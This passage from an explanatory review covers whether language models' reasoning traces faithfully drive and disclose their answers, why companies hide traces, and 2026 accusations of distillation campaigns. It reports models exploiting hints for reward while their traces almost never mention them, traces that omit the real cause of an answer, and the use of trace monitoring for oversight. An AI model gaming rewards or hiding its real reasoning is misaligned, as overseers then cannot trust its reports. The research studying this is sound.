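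Fu and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves the causal structure of reasoning and distillation doesn't. However, the distilled models failed mostly because the remark influenced them. The distilled models' answers depended on their reasoning in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, compared with 11 of 12 for R1 and QwQ-32B. After the researchers trained a 3B Qwen model with GRPO, it met the standard on four tasks instead of one, but replacing its reasoning had a slightly smaller effect than before. These results are better evidence that RLVR helps a model ignore distractions than that it makes the answer depend more on the trace.

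The same study also tested R1, which writes a trace and then a tidy solution before giving its answer. On nine-digit addition, replacing the solution with random text cut accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8%, while replacing the trace with random text left it at 99.4%. R1 therefore seems to draw its answer from the solution. The trace may still have helped, because R1 wrote the solution with the original trace in context.

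Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had models answer multiple-choice questions on common sense, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science, once before reasoning and again afterwards. Distilled models changed their answer 65% of the time, while QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B did so only 24% of the time. The distilled models were much less certain at the start, so their final answers depended more on the trace. The other two often had the right answer before reasoning, and when they did change an answer, the change more often corrected a mistake.

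In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to mislead models by adding a line to the end of a finished trace saying that a reliable expert suggested a different answer. In another test, they fine-tuned the models to memorize wrong answers. Distilled models switched to the suggested or memorized answer more often than models trained with reinforcement learning, and more often wrote a trace that justified the memorized answer.

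Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that distilled models rely more on memory. But a model that follows a line added to its trace is depending on the trace. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the two training methods, because the "RL-based" group included small Qwen3 models, which the Qwen team made mainly by distillation.

Two studies from 2026 also disagree about reinforcement learning. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted sentences from models' reasoning one at a time. Deleting a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but changed GPT-5.4's answer only 0.1% of the time when it judged whether a film review was positive. The researchers attribute the difference to reinforcement learning and cite "DeepSeek-R1" models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, whose answers to school-level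 mathematics problems changed more than 90% of the time. But DeepSeek's only R1 models of those sizes are distilled, so this part of the evidence shows that a distilled model can depend heavily on its reasoning steps.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer into the trace and let the model continue. They tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems and judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful. Within model families, supervised fine-tuning tended to preserve faithfulness, and adding RLVR could reduce it. Basu and Chakraborty report a drop of 10 to 14 points.

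Part of that drop could reflect an improvement. To pass the test, a model has to change its reasoning or its answer in response to the planted argument, so a model that spots the flaw and returns to its original answer fails. Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 better at reacting to planted errors, which could lower its score here. This can't explain the whole drop, because most of the failures Han and colleagues found were contradictions between the reasoning and the answer.

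The results fit together better if distilled models are more easily influenced by text, whether their own reasoning, a user's remark or an inserted line. RLVR models seem less easily influenced, partly because they often have the answer before they start reasoning. This reading is tentative because the models differ in much more than their training method. Fu and colleagues trained one 3B base model both ways on the same data, but tested only the effect of irrelevant numbers in a problem. The distilled version was more accurate on the original problems, but the RLVR version was more accurate on the altered ones.

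### Whether the trace mentions a hint

Even a trace that strongly affects the answer may leave out the real reason for it. In 2025, Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its trace.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and R1's in 39%. Traces that left it out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. As reinforcement learning on outcomes continued, traces mentioned hints modestly more often, and then the rate levelled off. In other training runs, the model learned to exploit hints to earn rewards and used them more and more often, but its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the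 time.

An outcome reward explains this well, because a model gets the same reward whether or not it mentions the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a model drifted toward following the hints, which is enough to score about 75% without doing the arithmetic. Models trained with most of the alternative methods also ended near 75%, so accuracy alone couldn't show which models were calculating.

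Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models in 2026, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Across 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate for R1 was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure for R1. Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledgment, so the higher rate doesn't show that R1 has become more likely to acknowledge hints. A second way of classifying the same traces gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so the exact percentages mean little.

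Models acknowledged a hint about a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had previously chosen the hinted answer 35.5% of the time. Young suggests this may be because safety training encourages models to point out rule-breaking, while nothing similar encourages them to admit deference.

Young also concludes that training method predicts disclosure better than size does. Size clearly predicts little, but the evidence about training is weak. The highest and lowest scorers, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale at 89.9% and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash at 39.7%, are both listed only as trained by reinforcement learning. The list includes no model trained by distillation alone. Young accessed the models through OpenRouter, the service that supplied the faulty R1 traces in Jose's legibility study.

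Lewis-Lim and colleagues included distilled models in a similar test and found that mentioning the hint and influencing the answer do not always go together. In some distilled models, the probability of the hinted answer rose steadily over a trace that never mentioned the hint, so the trace helped produce the answer without disclosing its source. In QwQ-32B, the probability was high from the start and stayed there, even when the trace mentioned the hint. Those traces correctly identified the cause of the answer but had little effect on it.

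### Rewarding the trace itself

Yu and colleagues also tried adding a reward for the trace to the reward for the answer, in two versions:

reward = score for the answer + α × sufficiency

reward = score for the answer + β × causal importance

To save computation, they measured causal importance at only ten points in each trace. Both versions worked best with a weight of 1. Each raised both measures without any teacher traces and kept accuracy about the same as ordinary RLVR. Neither reliably improved accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero, because the extra reward contains no information about how to solve the problem.

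A model could game the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, because the second model could then solve the problem itself. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter measure that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and the scores still rose. The traces had more concrete steps and calculations, though their wording became less varied. In general, rewarding a trace for how it looks can make it less informative, because the model may learn to write what the grader scores highly and reason in some other way.

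*FaithRL* (2026) instead rewards individual steps. In correctly answered school-level problems, an automatic judge that compared the steps with reference solutions accepted 68.3% of them, compared with 52.3% for GRPO. This is a useful measure of whether the steps are right, but a model can write correct steps and ignore them when answering. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often made the traces of image-reading models less faithful. It tried giving credit only when the answer was right and the trace consistently supported it, much like Wen and colleagues' stricter version of pass@k.

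The benefit of a joint objective can depend on the learning rate. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), standard fine-tuning raised accuracy from 75.7% to 78.3% but also raised a measure of unfaithfulness from 0.173 to 0.188. A joint objective reached the same accuracy and kept unfaithfulness at 0.173, but this advantage disappeared at a learning rate ten times higher.

Basu and Chakraborty propose the most direct reward for making a model's answer depend on its trace. During training, their method deletes a random step and rewards the model if the answer changes. They tested it on a 1.5B model with 200 problems and reported only the average reward, so it isn't yet clear whether the answers came to depend more on the steps. The method could also discourage useful habits such as checking work, because deleting a check of a correct calculation leaves the answer unchanged and earns no reward.

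## Why companies hide traces and what that does to distillation

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full reasoning trace, because the trace is part of the model's ordinary output. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only a summary of the trace or omit it. They have given several reasons, and by late 2026 the one they stressed most was that competitors might train on the traces.

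### What users can see

OpenAI follows both practices. Its open-weight gpt-oss models return the raw trace, but the models it hosts itself don't offer this "for the time being", according to *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI's guide for companies that host gpt-oss. The table shows what developers could get from each provider's programming interface in late 2026.

| Models | Available to developers | Returned by default |
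|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and other open-weight models | Full trace | Full trace |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Summary | Nothing |
| Newer Claude models, such as Fable 5.2 | Summary | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier Claude 4 models | Summary | Summary |
| Google's Gemini models | Summary | Nothing |

OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it doesn't expose raw reasoning tokens, and some customers must verify their organization before they can get even a summary from its latest models. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw trace, and a different model summarizes it. Claude may also refuse to write out its internal reasoning in the answer. Google offers "thought summaries", which it describes as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts.

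OpenAI and Anthropic charge for every token of the hidden trace. They also send developers an encrypted copy. Developers can't read it, but they return it with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, but Claude 4 switched to summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). OpenAI became slightly more open in February 2025, when it began showing fuller summaries for o3-mini a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1 with readable traces.

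### The reasons and their costs

OpenAI gave its reasons for hiding traces when it announced o1 in September 2024. The first was that it hoped to monitor traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. It argued that this works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so the company couldn't train the trace to follow its policies or to please users. A trace without that training may contain things OpenAI wouldn't want to show, so it hid the traces from users. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

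The monitoring argument has some merit. A company that shows its traces has a commercial reason to edit them, and the edited version may be less informative about how the model works. OpenAI wanted to avoid this pressure, and R1 is the best example of it. DeepSeek had people rewrite R1's early traces in a conversational first person because users find that style more engaging.

But a company can hide a model's traces and still shape them through training. Anthropic showed only summaries of Claude 4's traces, but says it directly supervised traces during reinforcement learning until the Claude 4.5 models. OpenAI trained o3 to imitate example traces as part of its safety training. Outsiders can look for signs of editing in a visible trace, but they have to rely on the company's account of how it trained a hidden one.

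User experience is a weaker reason to hide traces. Ronacher observes that open-weight models' traces can be long and confusing, which he considers a good reason to separate them from what users normally see. That justifies collapsing the trace by default, but not withholding it from a developer who asks for it.

The developer Simon Willison was unhappy with OpenAI's decision. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training on its work. Later results show that this concern is realistic. Training on R1's traces brought a much smaller student model close to R1 in mathematics, and other researchers got large gains from fewer than a thousand examples.

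Both companies now refer to this concern openly. OpenAI says in its documentation that it limits the reuse of encrypted traces partly to guard against distillation. *Preserved thinking*, a 2026 notice from Anthropic to developers, adds the safety argument that a model trained on Claude's reasoning can gain Claude's capabilities without the safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. This is plausible, since traces about mathematics or code don't teach a student when to refuse. The argument also counts against releasing any strong model with open weights.

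The restrictions cause problems for ordinary developers. Anthropic acknowledges that software that shortens or rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, often for good reasons, may now need changes. Developers can have the affected traces dropped instead, but the model then continues without that reasoning and may use many more tokens.

Outside researchers lose more, because they can't count unusual words in a hidden trace, cut it short to see whether the answer changes, or check whether it mentions a hint they gave the model. Public knowledge of closed models' traces therefore comes mostly from the companies and from evaluators they give special access, such as Apollo Research, which had such access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

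### Why a summary is a poor substitute

A summary is a second model's account of what the first one wrote, and it can be wrong. *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025), a news article, notes that OpenAI's earlier summaries contained occasional errors. It also explains that people want to see the steps because they can help a user notice that the model is on the wrong track. An accurate summary would serve that purpose fairly well and is quicker to read than 10,000 tokens of trace.

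Even an accurate summary leaves out much of the evidence a reader needs to judge whether the reasoning was sound. In the cafeteria problem, attempt D contained two mistakes that canceled out. A fair summary might be "subtracted the apples used at lunch, then added the new ones", which describes the correct attempt A equally well. The summarizer doesn't have to include the bad arithmetic, and without it a reader can't tell that D's reasoning was unsound.

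Some of the changes are deliberate. An OpenAI representative told eWeek (*OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*) that an extra processing step simplifies complicated explanations, removes unsafe ones and translates the result into the user's language. Such a step would remove most of the features that researchers study. It would put R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese into one language, and would probably remove o3's "illusions overshadow".

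An example in OpenAI's documentation shows how little a reader can infer from a summary of a model's reasoning. Asked for the capital of France, the model answers, "The capital of France is Paris." The summary is several times as long and includes the thought that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm, which the answer doesn't do. Without the trace, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model considered the idea and dropped it or the summarizer made it up.

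Summaries are also poor training data. A student trained on "subtracted the apples, then added the new ones" learns to describe a calculation without carrying it out. This fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that training on traces compressed by Claude produced a much weaker student than training on the full traces. On-policy distillation can't use a summary at all, because it needs the teacher's token probabilities.

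### Whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs

The best-known dispute over distillation concerns R1. OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using distillation to copy the abilities of American models. DeepSeek had already said in the supplement to its *Nature* paper that answers from OpenAI's models entered the pretraining data unintentionally, through ordinary web pages.

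Both sides therefore accept that some of OpenAI's text reached DeepSeek's models, but they disagree about whether DeepSeek collected it on purpose. DeepSeek's statement covers pretraining, so it doesn't address every claim about the later stages of training.

The US government took OpenAI's side in September 2026. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek has run organized campaigns since at least late 2024 to gather training data for R1 and V3. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of that data.

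The agencies' list of source models is hard to reconcile with the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The list includes Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released at least five months later. These models could have contributed to the updates DeepSeek made to R1 and V3 during 2025, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give for the activity, late 2024 to mid-2025. Only the older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have contributed to the first R1.

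R1 also probably didn't learn to reason by directly copying o1, since OpenAI never showed users o1's raw traces. DeepSeek could still have collected o1's answers, or step-by-step solutions from models such as GPT-4o. R1-Zero's gains from reinforcement learning, and a similar test on a Qwen model that predates o1, show that DeepSeek had a method that worked without a teacher's traces, but they don't rule out that it also used some.

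### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic made the first detailed accusations of the year in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
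| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

The larger campaigns mostly targeted skills such as coding, but two of the three campaigns also involved traces. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write out plausible reasoning for answers that were already complete, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total, but that many good examples would still be far more than *s1* or *LIMO* needed.

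In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs of distillation attacks on Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a digest of press coverage, puts one Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges aimed at Claude's chain-of-thought reasoning.

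On September 30, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from its models. It first observed the campaign in early July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators did not break the company's encryption or get into stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the activity to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

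Anthropic has given more detail about its attributions, citing IP addresses, payment patterns and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that industry partners saw some of the same actors. Outsiders still can't examine the logs.

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. None of the three named in February had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China also warned of countermeasures if the US tries to constrain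 Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

Tian is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic agrees. It calls distillation legitimate in general and notes that AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller ones. It objects to fake accounts, broken terms of service and copying by competitors. The agencies are less careful about this distinction in their advisory. They list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, although OpenAI released that model for anyone to download, with its traces visible.

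The advisory also claims that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The published figures can't establish that because, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, they don't measure how much Chinese AI depends on the practice. A count of exchanges doesn't show how many ended up in training data or how much they improved a model.

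Companies may respond by making their outputs less useful for training. The agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, and Anthropic is developing safeguards with a similar aim. It wants to avoid making Claude worse for legitimate customers, but a customer wrongly suspected of distillation might have no way of noticing that they were getting worse responses.

### Training on reconstructed traces

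A developer who has only a closed model's answers can have another model write traces for them. Wang tested this in *TraceForge* (October 2026). A Qwen model, the generator, was trained on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max to fill in the missing trace, given the context and the final answer. A second model, the critic, learned to tell genuine Qwen traces from generated ones, and the two then trained against each other for five rounds. An earlier critic, smaller than the generator, learned shortcuts and didn't help.

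GPT-6.1 Sol rated how likely each trace was to be genuine. Real Qwen traces averaged 0.66, and the generator's final traces averaged 0.68, or 0.82 when the critic picked the best of four. The generated traces probably scored higher than the real ones because they had more of the features the judge associates with Qwen. The rating doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct.

Wang then trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on five versions of the same 5,000 examples from coding-agent sessions. Wang tested them on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which consist of short programming problems.

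| Source of traces | Source of answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| TraceForge | Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0% | 24.6% |
| Trace Inversion | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| TraceForge | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.1% | 60.1% |

The first two rows have the same questions and answers, so only the traces differ. Training on the reconstructed traces gave scores 3.7 and 7.1 points higher, or about 6 and 27 more problems solved. Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from reasoning in the style of its own model family, but acknowledges that the comparisons "do not isolate family style from every other difference between the pipelines". For example, the generator was given the answer before it wrote the trace, and the critic chose among several attempts.

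Each result also comes from a single training run, and scores varied a lot during training. On HumanEval+, the student trained on Fable 5's traces was 10 points ahead at step 600 and 34 points behind at step 1,200. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints.

A more basic problem is that the Fable 5 traces may be summaries rather than real traces. Wang took them from a public dataset of coding sessions, but Anthropic's interface returns only summaries, and Wang writes that "No provider gives us the real reasoning trace anyway". If the dataset contains summaries, the experiment shows that a reconstructed trace can be better training material than a summary. That would fit the other evidence about compressed traces, but it would not show how reconstructed traces compare with Fable 5's actual reasoning.

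The third row is also evidence that style is not the whole explanation. Qwen3.8-Max's traces are in the family style by definition, yet its student did far worse than either student of Fable 5. Wang's explanation is that the quality of the teacher's answers matters too. In another variant, Qwen3.8-Max wrote new answers to match the reconstructed traces, and the student did about as well as with Fable 5's own answers. However, the generator had seen Fable 5's answers when it wrote those traces, so some of the answers' content may have reached the student through the traces.

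Reconstruction can also fail badly. Trace Inversion, an earlier method from 2026, produced numbered steps in a generic voice that often restated the answer without deriving it. The student trained on them peaked at 22.0% on HumanEval+ and then collapsed, with increasingly repetitive output. Wang reports that the method's developers had found that training on its traces could beat training on answers alone, and sometimes training on the original traces, but worked less well for coding.

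Wang presents TraceForge as a legal way around hidden traces, but its main version still trains a student on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's complaint in February was about unauthorized training on Claude's outputs in general. A reconstructed trace is also only a plausible explanation of a known answer, much like those Cetin and colleagues' teacher model wrote after being given the solution, so it isn't evidence of how the teacher reasoned.

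### What this changes for the two methods

Reinforcement learning on checked answers needs problems and a program to check the answers, so hiding traces hardly affects it. Closed models can even help with it without showing their traces. Anthropic reports that distillers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had it grade responses as a reward model would.

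Distillation from closed models has become harder. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues built *s1* on traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. Developers who request Gemini's thoughts through the documented option now get summaries, which would make a much weaker dataset. Their remaining options are to train on answers alone, reconstruct the traces or use an open-weight teacher.

Open-weight teachers have the clearest advantages because they provide complete traces, and a developer who runs one can also get the token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. Muennighoff and colleagues switched to R1's traces for s1.1, and NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write the traces for its Nemotron coding models. OpenAI also offers an open-weight teacher, gpt-oss-120b, and students trained on its traces beat students trained on R1's in all four of Li, Xi and colleagues' comparisons.

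This leaves fewer teachers to choose from, and students copy wording very easily. Many new models may therefore take their style of reasoning from a handful of open models, including whatever the open models' developers edited into it. Wang mentions a belief among model developers that students of already distilled models tend to get stuck in loops, and saw such loops in the student of Qwen3.8-Max. The Nemotron models give reason to doubt this belief, because they learned well from the traces of DeepSeek-V4, whose own training ends with on-policy distillation.

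Companies that hide their models' traces can still use the full traces to distill their largest models into smaller ones. Everyone else works from answers, reconstructed traces or a weaker teacher.
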